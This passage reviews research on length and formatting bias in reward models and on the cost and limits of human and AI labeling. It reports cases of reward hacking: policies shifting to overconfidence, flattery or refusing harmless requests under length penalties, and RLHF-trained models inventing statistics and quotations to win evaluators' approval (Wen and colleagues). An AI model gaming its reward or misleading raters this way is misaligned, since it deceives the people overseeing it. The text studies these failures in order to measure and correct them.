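The simplest correction is to rebalance the data by dropping pairs. This worked for Singhal and colleagues on Stack Exchange upvotes but not on WebGPT's comparisons. In a survey of 30 published works on such corrections, Lamparth and colleagues describe a later attempt on the WebGPT data by Bu and colleagues. This time the reward model lost only 3.2 points of accuracy, but the trained policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training. With GPT-4o as judge, the trained policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%.

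Rebalancing discards some pairs in which the longer answer won because it was better. On questions where annotators had preferred the longer answer, rebalancing more than doubled the reward model's error rate.

Adding training pairs avoids that loss. A method called RRM adds pairs that include answers written for other questions, so that features unrelated to the question no longer predict the winner. It raised a policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval from 33.5% to 52.5%, and the answers got shorter. Kim and colleagues added artificial pairs designed to separate length from content. The win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%, and answers again got shorter. Both gains are large, but each was measured on one family of models by an AI judge. RRM also lowered the reward model's accuracy on reasoning questions from 94.6% to 90.6%.

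### Separating length from quality during training

A reward model can also learn length and quality as separate scores. Shen and colleagues, whose audit of three reward models appeared earlier, trained a main model *q* together with a small model *b* that was meant to absorb the length bias. This is a product of experts, because it multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales the result. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that is the same as adding their score gaps:

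$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big([q(y_1) - q(y_2)] + [b(y_1) - b(y_2)]\big)$$

Suppose raters choose the longer of two equally good answers 60% of the time. If *b* gives the longer answer a lead of 0.4, that accounts for their choices, and *q* doesn't need to include a length bonus. The developer then discards *b* and trains the policy on *q* alone. People preferred this policy to one trained with an ordinary reward model 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half. Its answers were shorter in all six configurations tested. Few studies of these corrections used human judges, so this is some of the better evidence that a correction can work.

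ODIN does something similar with two outputs from one network, a quality score *r<sub>Q</sub>* and a length score *r<sub>L</sub>*. Leaving aside a term that keeps the outputs distinct, it minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(r_Q + r_L) + \lambda\big(|\text{corr}(r_Q, \ell)| - \text{corr}(r_L, \ell)\big)$$

The first part fits the sum of the two scores to the raters' choices. The second pushes the quality score's correlation with length towards zero and the length score's correlation towards one. Policy training uses only the quality score. In the original tests, policies trained this way scored higher than others at the same answer length. Bu and colleagues found no such advantage on the WebGPT data, where ODIN won 28% of comparisons and lost 31%. However, its answers were about a fifth shorter than its rival's. Kim and colleagues got a worse result, but their ODIN policy also scored below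 the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

Both designs attribute to length whatever it can predict, including real quality that tends to come with it. Bu and colleagues therefore kept ODIN's length score and added it back with a weight that depends on the question. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, the resulting policy beat the uncorrected one by 37% to 28%, with shorter answers. This result comes from one training run, but varying the weight by question is consistent with the votes on Search Arena, where length mattered less for factual lookups.

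### Adjusting the scores afterwards

Retraining a reward model is expensive, and a developer may not have the original data. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, instead correct the scores of a finished model. They plot reward against length for a large set of answers, fit a smooth curve *r̄*(*ℓ*) for the average reward at each length, and subtract it:

$$\hat{\Delta} = [r(y_1) - r(y_2)] - [\bar{r}(\ell_1) - \bar{r}(\ell_2)]$$

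Suppose answers of about 1,000 characters have an average reward of 2.0 and answers of about 2,000 characters average 2.8. Before calibration, a long answer that scores 3.0 ranks above a short one that scores 2.4. Calibration subtracts the average reward for each answer's length, which leaves the long answer with 0.2 and the short one with 0.4, so the short one ranks higher. Calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on one processor.

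On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, this calibration raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 2.93 points. Deducting a fixed amount per character before calibrating raised the gain to 3.11 points. The fixed deduction alone, a much cruder correction, gave 2.18 points, less than a point below the curve. The curve's main advantage is that it adapts to each model, whereas a fixed deduction can be too small to matter for a reward model with widely spread scores and far too large for one with narrowly spread scores.

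Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to train policies. They sampled five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest, and applied direct preference optimization. These are the results for a Llama 3 policy with 8 billion parameters:

| Reward | Length-controlled win rate | Mean characters | Average on eight benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
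| Before training | 23.9% | 1,967 | 62.7 |
| Ordinary | 41.8% | 2,404 | 60.5 |
| Fixed length deduction | 50.0% | 1,989 | 61.8 |
| Calibrated | 51.4% | 1,867 | 61.9 |

The calibrated reward raised the win rate by nearly ten points while shortening the answers, and it recovered most of the benchmark accuracy lost through training. Three other pairings of policies and reward models gave similar results. The same method can correct for headers, lists and bold text, and doing so raised RewardBench accuracy by 1.86 points.

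The method assumes that longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones. Where they are better, it removes credit for real quality, as style control on leaderboards also does. Huang and colleagues offer a setting that subtracts only part of the curve, but to choose how much to subtract, a developer would need to know how much of the relationship between length and reward is bias.

### Editing the reward model from inside

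Before it produces a score, a reward model represents each answer as a long list of numbers, its hidden state *h*. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, look for the direction in this space that corresponds to length. They average the hidden states of verbose correct answers, subtract the average for concise correct answers to the same questions, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction *p*. They then remove each answer's component along it:

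$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

Null-space projection removes the part of a vector *h* that lies along a direction *p*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *p* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). A model that scores answers as 0.2 times the first number plus 0.5 times the second would have given 2.6 before the projection and gives 2.0 after it. The projection removes everything the first number contributed to the score, including any useful information. It needs a few hundred examples and no retraining.

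*SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to remove formatting bias from a reward model. This separate network rewrites the reward model's hidden states as combinations of a few features from a very large dictionary. Many of the features are recognizable, such as one that responds to the asterisks around bold text. Sun and colleagues had a language model write 500 pairs of answers with the same content, one formatted and one plain. They picked the ten features that rose most strongly and consistently with formatting, set them to zero and ran the rest of the reward model.

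They tested six reward models on RM-Bench, which pairs right and wrong answers in different styles. The method raised average accuracy from 46.2% to 53.5% when the wrong answer had the better formatting and lowered it from 88.1% to 83.0% when the right one did. Accuracy fell by one point when both had the same formatting. Formatting had been helping the original models when the right answer had the better formatting, so the fall from 88.1% isn't a fault. An unbiased model would do equally well whichever answer had the better formatting, and the method reduced the gap from 41.9 points to 29.5. Some of the remaining gap may come from length, which also varies between the benchmark's styles.

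Sun and colleagues conclude that sparse features are necessary, because accuracy collapsed when they tried a simpler edit. That result shows only that one crude edit fails. The edit subtracted the average difference between formatted and plain answers from every hidden state. One Skywork model was then right 81.5% of the time when the right answer was plainer but only 20.8% of the time when it was more formatted, so it chose the plainer answer about four times in five. This edit subtracts the same amount from every answer, even those with no formatting. Projection removes only what each answer contains, and it barely affected accuracy on a general benchmark in tests by Fein and colleagues.

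The sparse method can also overcorrect. Sun and colleagues found features in the Skywork model and switched them off in another model, Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose from 33.9% to 62.3% when the wrong answer had the better formatting, but fell from 91.9% to 54.2% when the right answer did.

### Penalizing length in the objective

Direct preference optimization has no separate reward model to edit, so Park and colleagues put the correction into the training objective. If *r* is the policy's implicit reward, the probability that the preferred answer *y<sub>w</sub>* beats the rejected answer *y<sub>l</sub>* becomes

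$$\sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)$$

If the preferred answer is 300 tokens longer and *α* is 0.001, the last term adds 0.3. This gives the preferred answer a 57% predicted chance of winning before the policy has learned anything from the pair, so the policy has less to learn. If the preferred answer is shorter, the term is negative and the policy has to change more. Ideal training would produce the policy that maximizes the original reward minus *α* for every token.

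The penalty stopped the runaway growth in length on Anthropic's dialogues but did less well on summaries. In one setting, the policy's win rate fell from about 56% to 45%. Lamparth and colleagues estimate that this drop is statistically significant, though Park and colleagues had judged that it was not. In 11 of 12 settings with a penalty, length still explained 19–37% of the variation in the implicit reward of answers the policy wrote.

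### Reward models that now prefer wrong answers

Several recent reward models were trained on data that their developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues tested whether this had overcorrected. For each of a set of GSM8K school mathematics questions, they collected a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a rewritten correct answer more than twice as long. A reward model should prefer the correct answer, at either length, to the incorrect one. The table gives the share of questions on which it did, before and after null-space projection.

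| Reward model | Concise, before | Verbose, before | Concise, after | Verbose, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |

The older model has the familiar bias toward long answers. It can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones when they are equally long, and does well only when the right answer is longer. The AllenAI model has the opposite bias. It identifies a right answer 81% of the time when the answer is concise, but only 56% of the time when it is padded. Choosing a wrong answer over a right one is still an error, even though people may reasonably prefer concise answers.

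A small model wrote the long rewrites, so some may contain new mistakes. Those mistakes probably explain little of the AllenAI model's gap, because projection closed most of it without changing the answers. A bigger uncertainty is how far the result extends beyond mathematics. On AlpacaEval's general questions, the three Skywork models still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers to the same question, and the AllenAI model's preference for shorter ones was weak. These models seem to lower scores more for padding in a worked solution than for length in general. If so, a single correction for length would be too strong for some questions and too weak for others.

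Projection worked well for three of the four newer models, but for Skywork-Llama-8B the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. For the older model, projection closed the gap by reducing accuracy to chance level in both cases, which removed the bias without making the model more useful. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues don't consider this a meaningful loss because it is under five points, but the top five models on that benchmark are also only about five points apart.

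Projection also worked on hedging. Beginning a correct answer with "I'm not entirely sure" or a similar phrase lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points, and projection almost eliminated this loss. Projection failed on sycophancy. The AllenAI model often accepted a user's wrong suggestion on mathematics questions it could answer by itself, and removing the direction for agreement raised the acceptance rate from 75.6% to 88.7%. On questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its acceptance of correct suggestions fell from 96.3% to 27.6%. Agreement and correctness seem to share a direction, so removing it can't separate them.

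### When the pressure moves to another feature

Length is rarely the only thing a reward model gets wrong, so a policy that can no longer earn reward with extra words may exploit another error instead, even when the length correction is the right size. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They demonstrated it by training a 3-billion-parameter Llama policy with GRPO and a Skywork reward model, deducting *λ* points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting four times.

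| | Before training | *λ* = 0 | *λ* = 4 | *λ* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open questions) | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

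The strongest penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the policy wrong much more often on open questions and raised its stated confidence in its answers. Neither problem appeared in training without a penalty, so the penalty caused both. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the correction a success.

The cause of the damage is less clear. Lamparth and colleagues argue that a length penalty discourages hedging and that reward models favour confident answers anyway. The second point is well supported. In tests by Fein and colleagues, this same reward model's accuracy fell by 27 points when correct answers were prefaced with doubt. But Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether the reward model was rewarding confidence in these runs. Stated confidence rose by 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so the policy may have got worse at answering without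 lowering its stated confidence to match, in which case *overcorrection* would be the better name.

The strongest penalty was also severe for the size of the problem. Without a penalty, training lengthened answers by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256. With the strongest penalty, answers ended up 22 tokens shorter than before training. Results also varied considerably across the four runs, and the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy under the strongest penalty runs from 0.29 to 0.52. The milder penalty produced smaller changes in the same direction, most of which could be chance. The experiment shows that a length penalty can do serious harm that the usual checks miss, but it tested only one small policy with one reward model.

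Other researchers have seen similar shifts. Miao and colleagues trained policies with a length penalty, and the win rate still declined late in training. By then the policies were refusing harmless requests, which the penalty did nothing to discourage. However, Miao and colleagues didn't count refusals in a policy trained without the penalty, so the penalty may not have caused them. Another team gave less weight to preference pairs that seemed to teach a reward model unwanted biases. In some of those pairs, a long, helpful answer was preferred to a short refusal, and the new reward model's accuracy on one set of harmless requests was 44 points lower than the original's.

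It is hard to predict what a policy will exploit instead when length is penalized. In one dataset, eight models replied to people describing a personal conflict. Replies that endorsed a poster whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the post. A length penalty might therefore encourage flattery. Yet in the GRPO runs, the policy's tendency to abandon correct answers under pushback didn't change measurably.

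### A correction that passed its test

Lamparth and colleagues also tested finished corrections under best-of-*n*. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 64 answers to each question, and five reward models each selected the highest-scoring answer before and after correction. On AlpacaEval questions, Huang and colleagues' calibration nearly eliminated the average correlation between length and reward, cutting it from 0.316 to 0.037.

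But that correlation pools answers to all the questions, whereas best-of-*n* compares only answers to the same question. Within each question, the average strength of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the four newer reward models, a weak preference for longer answers became a preference for shorter ones.

Subtracting a fitted length curve from the reward can introduce a bias against length where there was none. Suppose answers to one question are about 100 words long and average 1 point, while answers to a harder question are about 300 words long and average 3 points. Within each question, the reward doesn't depend on length. The curve fitted to all the answers still rises by 1 point per 100 words, so subtracting it makes a 150-word answer to the first question score half a point less than an equally good 100-word one.

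| Reward model | Win rate after calibration | Win rate after projection |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 51.2% | 51.8% |

These are length-controlled win rates against the answers that the uncorrected reward model picked, so 50% means no change. Calibration made two models worse and two slightly better. On mathematics questions, it lowered the AllenAI model's accuracy from 71.5% to 67.9%. Projection did better overall, but its worst result was on the AllenAI model, even though it had corrected that model's preference for concise answers well on GSM8K.

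Most of these differences are only a point or two. Fein and Lamparth also worked on both papers, and projection is their own method, so the comparison isn't neutral. They ran calibration with one standard setting for all the reward models, as Huang and colleagues had done, although Huang and colleagues had also offered a way to tune it. Calibration produced large gains when Huang and colleagues used it to train policies, even though that procedure also compared answers to the same question. Huang and colleagues' reward models strongly preferred longer answers, while the newer ones have little of that preference left, so an imperfect correction can improve them less and harm them more easily.

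### Why a fixed set of answers can't settle it

Developers usually test a correction by scoring a fixed collection of answers with the old and new reward models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can reliably distinguish a successful correction from overcorrection or bias substitution, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer in the collection. This is because the effect of a correction depends on what else the policy can write.

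Suppose a reward model's score is true quality plus 0.1 for every 100 tokens, as in the earlier example, plus 0.3 for an overconfident tone. A developer removes the length bonus and uses the corrected reward to train two starting models, each of which can give one of two answers.

| Starting model | Possible answer | Tokens | True quality | Old reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
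| A | Padded | 600 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| A | Concise and accurate | 200 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| B | Padded | 600 | 0.8 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| B | Short and overconfident | 200 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Under the old reward, strong training leads both models to write the padded answer. Under the corrected reward, model A switches to a better answer and model B to a worse one. Any test on a fixed set of answers gives the same result in both cases, because the answers and the two reward models are the same. The proof uses four starting models instead of two, and adds the cases where quality rises despite a shift to another unwanted feature and where quality falls without one.

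A good fixed test could still reveal the bonus for overconfidence, but not whether a particular policy will exploit it. The theorem also proves only that such cases exist, not that they are common, and it applies to test answers from a source other than the starting model. With enough answers from the starting model itself, a developer could in principle use the exponential formula for ideal training to estimate what the trained policy would write.

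Fixed tests only partly predict how well reward models work in use. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise. The models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well they worked under best-of-*n* and 0.61 with how well they worked in reinforcement learning.

### Testing what the policy writes

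The alternative is to optimize separately against the old and corrected rewards and compare the resulting answers. The tester needs to measure the change in true quality and in each unwanted feature that the correction did not target.

| | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Quality stays the same | No useful effect | Neutral substitution |
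| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that this information is enough to classify a correction. The proof is short because the outcomes are defined by the same two quantities, but measuring those quantities is harder. They recommend best-of-*n* or a short training run, with at least two starting models from different families, and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If quality falls, the developer can try subtracting only part of the length term. If some fraction improves quality, the full correction was too large. If every fraction lowers it, length probably carried real information about quality.

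Testing the policy also detects changes in the scale of the reward. When Fein and colleagues removed the direction for hedging from one Skywork model, the average gap between good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 shrank from 20.2 points to 5.2, while the model's accuracy changed by about a tenth of a point. A policy trained on the edited reward with the same *β* would move much less from its starting point, which a ranking test wouldn't show. GRPO would largely cancel this effect because it rescales rewards.

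By this standard, none of the 30 works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed gave enough evidence to show that its correction succeeded. In five, the correction lowered quality in at least one setting, although for two of these the evidence comes only from the new best-of-*n* tests. Another 12 showed that a policy improved but didn't adequately track the other features. The remaining 13 either didn't measure the policy's quality or didn't isolate the correction's effect on it. None of the 30 measured whether the corrected policy had become more confident.

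A method can fail to meet that strict standard and still work. Human judges preferred the product of experts, calibration raised win rates for four pairings of policy and reward model, and the methods that added preference pairs had some of the largest reported gains. It would be odd if all of these improvements hid some greater harm. But the policies may not have improved as much as the scores suggest, particularly where the only judge was another language model. Length-controlled win rates are also imperfect, since instructing one model to write longer or shorter answers moved its rate between 23% and 29%.

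A test on the policy also cannot rule out substitution altogether, because it covers only the features on the tester's list. An independent audit of the Skywork reward model used in the GRPO runs found that it favoured made-up quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words, which few developers would have thought to check. Measuring true quality is even harder, because most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with an answer key like TriviaQA's, so someone has to judge the answers.

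## What labels cost and what raters can check

Developers can have an answer judged for free by volunteers, for less than a cent by a language model, or for a few dollars or more by a practising lawyer. At any of these prices, the rater may not have checked whether the answer is right.

### Prices

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), an early study of training on AI-generated preferences, estimated that a human label cost $0.67 and an AI label $0.06. The human figure came from multiplying Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words by the 304 words in a typical comparison. It left out the cost of training annotators and any premium for expertise. When labeling is priced by the word, a policy becomes more expensive to supervise as its answers get longer.

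The price gap between human and AI labels has since widened. A textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), puts the price of a human preference label at $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10, against less than $0.01 for a label from a strong model. In *HRLAIF* (2024), comparing nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32 with GPT-3.5 and about ¥150 with human annotators, but GPT-3.5's labels were much less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open questions. Breaking the judgment into stages raised GPT-3.5's overall accuracy by 9.75% and added only ¥0.03 per prompt.

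The quoted price of human labels can understate the cost of usable ones, because buyers discard some of the work. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) asked crowdworkers and local students whether "they" in a sentence referred to one person or several. Crowdworkers nominally cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded the work of unreliable participants and still had to pay them, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Students cost $68.75. The study's figures imply that about 69% of all the crowdworkers' labels were correct, compared with 81% of the students'.

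Experts cost far more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (October 2026) reported that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour. That rate isn't typical. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, a job board's daily survey of advertised pay, found on 4 December that median rates for US residents in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 an hour at one platform to $300 at another. Advertised rates don't show how many people were hired at them, or how much the developer paid on top.

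The JudgmentBench study of 51 attorneys gives a better idea of the cost per judgment. Yang and colleagues valued the time of attorneys from large law firms at $1,000 an hour and that of attorneys from a data company at $125. The median comparison took 1.92 minutes, or $4 at the lower rate and $32 at the higher one. Scoring one piece of work against a rubric took 4.73 minutes, or about $10 and $79.

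The rubric scores also identified the piece that Yang and colleagues had designed to be better less often, 54.2% of the time compared with 66.9% for direct comparisons. However, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the attorneys may have made the comparisons quickly partly because they relied on shortcuts, such as choosing the longer piece, so the time saved may partly reflect less checking.

| Who judges | Cost per judgment | Time per judgment | One measure of reliability |
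|---|---|---|---|
| Arena's volunteers | Nothing | Not recorded | Agreed with experts 68% of the time, without ties |
| Crowdworkers (pronouns) | $0.41, or $0.93 if usable | About a minute | About 69% correct |
| Attorneys (legal work) | $4 to $32 | 1.9 minutes | Agreed with the majority of other attorneys 66% of the time |
| Language models | Under $0.01 | Seconds | Agreed with people 87% of the time on narrow yes-or-no questions |

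The last column can't be used to rank the four groups, because they did different tasks. Deciding which of two legal memos is better is much harder than deciding what a pronoun refers to. The attorneys also usually saw different versions of the work, so some of their disagreement may have come from differences between the texts.

### What agreement measures

The 87% in the table comes from *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), in which six people and a language model judged whether answers broke particular rules. People agreed with one another 88.9% of the time and with the model 86.7% of the time. For a narrow question like this, paying for a person seems to add very little. A language model can also agree with careful people more than crowdworkers do. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated text-labeling tasks from 14 papers and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance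 and 1 is perfect. Agreement with the human coders was 0.329 for language models and 0.199 for crowdworkers, neither of which is high. The models were closer to the human coders in 11 of the 14 papers.

How well a language model judge agrees with people depends on which people the researchers choose. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 summaries with two sets of human ratings. The scores had a correlation of 0.55 with a panel of three experts and only 0.04 with a panel of five crowdworkers. A developer who had seen only one of these results could have called the judge fairly good or useless, depending on the panel.

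The paper warns against concluding that the crowdworkers did bad work, since their ratings were consistent with one another. They were apparently rating something else. The experts could see each other's ratings in a second round, which may have made them agree more. Consistency doesn't prove that either panel was measuring quality, because raters who all favour longer summaries would also be very consistent.

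The RLHF textbook calls human data "high-noise and low-bias". If that is right, buying more labels helps. Suppose each rater independently has a 60% chance of choosing the better of two answers. A majority of 11 raters will choose it about 75% of the time. But if the worse answer is longer, and its length gives each rater a 60% chance of choosing it, the majority will be wrong about 75% of the time. Extra labels reduce random mistakes, but they also make a shared preference for length more certain to decide the result. The textbook's description may be fair for human data in general, but the audits and leaderboard votes give good reason to doubt it for length.

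### The price of opening six links

The difference between seeing and checking is clearest with citations. For *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) paid annotators $0.38 per answer without citations and $1.00 per answer with them. An answer with citations took about four minutes to assess, because annotators had to decide whether each statement was supported and whether each source supported it. The pay worked out to about $15 an hour.

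If an answer has six citations, a rater needs perhaps two seconds to notice them. Checking all six takes six minutes, assuming the rater can open each page and find the relevant passage in one minute, which is optimistic for a long document.

| Hourly rate | Noticing six citations | Checking six citations |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0.01 | $1.50 |
| $125 | $0.07 | $12.50 |
| $400 | $0.22 | $40.00 |

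A full check costs 180 times as much as noticing the citations, whatever the wage. Each comparison involves two answers, so fully checking both costs $3.00 at the lowest wage. For 60,000 comparisons, the number OpenAI's researchers used for their first summarization models, full checks would cost $180,000, and noticing the citations would cost $1,000. These totals depend on the assumed times, but the gap would still be large if those times were doubled or halved.

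Checking citations would have been worthwhile in 2023. Liu and colleagues found that only 74.5% of citations in four commercial search chatbots supported the sentence they accompanied. If errors were independent, an answer with six citations would have had a 17% chance of all six being sound. A rater who opened two at random would have found a bad one in about 45% of answers, at a cost of $0.50 per answer if the rater earned $15 an hour. Spot checks are therefore a reasonable compromise when errors are this common, but they work less well when most citations are sound and one is badly wrong.

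Paying raters a flat fee per answer gives them an incentive to skip the check. At $1.00 per answer, cutting the time spent on each from four minutes to thirty seconds raises a rater's earnings from $15 to $120 an hour, unless someone notices. Holmstrom and Milgrom's factory workers on piece rates have the same incentive to rush. Hourly pay removes it but doesn't by itself give raters a reason to open the links.

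Automated checking doesn't remove the cost either. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) describes a system that restates a claim, retrieves the cited source and decides whether the source supports it. Retrieval cost several times as much as the other two stages combined. The paper suggests that journals with many citations to verify concentrate on those behind central conclusions and numerical findings.

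### How often people check, and whether it matters to them

Ordinary users seldom check citations. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five, and the citations were either relevant or taken at random from other people's questions. Participants checked the citations on 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. They trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, though relevant citations increased trust more than random ones did.

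Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one, which seems to conflict with the Search Arena votes, where additional citations did help. The results may differ because each participant in this experiment saw the same number of citations every time, and so couldn't compare five with one as a rater shown two answers side by side can. If so, pairwise comparison, the standard way to collect preference data, may encourage people to reward a citation count they would otherwise ignore. None of these studies tested this directly.

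*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports a larger experiment with 4,927 people chosen to represent US adults. Adding links to an AI search result made people trust it more and made them more willing to share it. Invented or broken links had the same effect as valid ones. The effect was larger for people without a college degree, so education offers some protection, although more educated participants trusted AI search results more in general. The questions all concerned public affairs, where many people already have opinions.

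Participants who saw links clicked more and spent more time on the results, but average trust still didn't depend on whether the links worked. This weakens the hope that raters will discover bad citations as long as the interface invites them to look.

### Raters with time limits and good pay

Unpaid volunteers and ordinary users have little reason to be careful, but Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave their evaluators a reason in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In the first task, a model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer, and evaluators had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. They earned $3 for a correct decision and $1.50 for a wrong one, or $60 and $30 an hour if they used the full three minutes. In the second task, computer science and electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge a program and could write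 and run their own tests.

Wen and colleagues trained small models with RLHF and had people evaluate the models' answers from before and after training. For question answering, they used two reward models, one trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other on verdicts from people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit. For programming, they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, to imitate the few simple tests that evaluators usually wrote.

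| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed human verdicts | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the models were barely better at answering questions or writing programs, but people approved their work more often. The evaluators spent at least as much time checking as before. They used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and their average time on programs rose from 540 to 558 seconds. The trained models invented statistics and quotations that the evaluators found convincing, chose passages selectively and made more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Their programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

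Invented quotations resemble richness proxies, since both make an answer look better supported. But Wen and colleagues didn't measure whether longer answers or more quotations caused the approvals, so the experiment is evidence about hard-to-check answers in general. The models tested had about 7 billion parameters and are now old.

The time limit mattered. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,750 words, which no one can read carefully in three minutes. The questions were answerable, since people without a time limit had produced the answer key. But collecting training labels from untimed raters wouldn't have been enough to solve the problem. The reward model trained on their verdicts raised approvals of wrong answers by 24.1 points, about the same as the 23.5 points from Arena votes. Training against actual correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the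 imperfect rewards were the cause.

### Whether better-paid labels would solve the problem

One response to these problems is to hire specialists and pay them properly, since their knowledge should help when a wrong answer looks plausible to an outsider. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to judge claims in reports that AI research agents had written on the specialists' own subjects. To make the conditions favourable, they recruited people with PhD-level knowledge who had published in the relevant field, let them choose the reports they felt most confident about, and told them that full payment depended on passing hidden tests.

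The specialists were right about only 60.8% of the hidden test claims. Four-fifths of those claims contained planted errors, such as a misattributed source or a conclusion that went too far, so the specialists must have missed at least about a quarter of the planted errors, even if they misjudged every sound claim. Huang and colleagues note that verifying a single claim can take hours and that one report may contain hundreds. At that rate, no realistic fee would cover a complete check of a long report.

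Other evidence also suggests that hiring better-paid or better-educated raters won't remove the preference for length. The mostly college-educated users of Scale AI's Showdown and the attorneys in the JudgmentBench study both tended to choose the longer answer, though they may have had good reasons.

Replacing human raters with language models makes labels cheaper but doesn't reliably remove the bias toward longer answers, which some newer judges still show. A more capable model doesn't always agree more closely with experts either. In the JudgmentBench study, GPT-5.4's ranking of the three quality levels had an average correlation of 0.375 with the attorneys' ranking, while the smaller GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.611. A ranking of only three items is a crude measure, so this doesn't show that the smaller model is the better judge, but it does show that price is an unreliable guide to a judge's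 quality. In the rubric runs, the policy padded its answers even with the costlier judge.

Money seems to help more when it changes what raters are asked to do. In later rounds, Huang and colleagues had an AI agent search the literature and supply evidence whenever it disagreed with the existing label. The specialist then decided which side had the better case. Over four rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 90.9%. Specialists who couldn't find every error unaided could often recognize one when shown the evidence.

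*FactReview* (2026) reports a similar gain in speed. Ten graduate students with reviewing experience looked for problems in research papers. Working alone, they found an average of 5.6 known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes. With a report from a system that checks a paper's claims against evidence, they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes, including time spent reading the report. With help from Codex, a general coding agent, they found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes. Model calls for the claim-checking system cost $3.20 per paper, less than 15 minutes of a rater's time at $15 an hour.

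These results seem to contradict Wen and colleagues, whose evaluators did worse when a model argued its case. One likely reason for the difference is that RLHF had trained those models to win approval, while the fact-checking agents had to produce evidence against an existing claim and had not been rewarded for persuading the same people. Training the fact-checking agents on reviewers' approval could give them the same fault. The more cautious conclusion is that giving raters help with checking is worth more than paying them a higher hourly rate, provided that the helper isn't optimized to please them.

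### Surge AI's criticism of Arena

Surge AI, which sells paid labels, makes the strongest public case for them. It argues that Arena's visitors skim two answers for a couple of seconds and click on whichever looks more impressive. Nobody pays them to be careful or removes those who repeatedly vote for false answers. The company reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one, the visitor preferred an answer that wrongly said a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches, and the rectangular one has 117.

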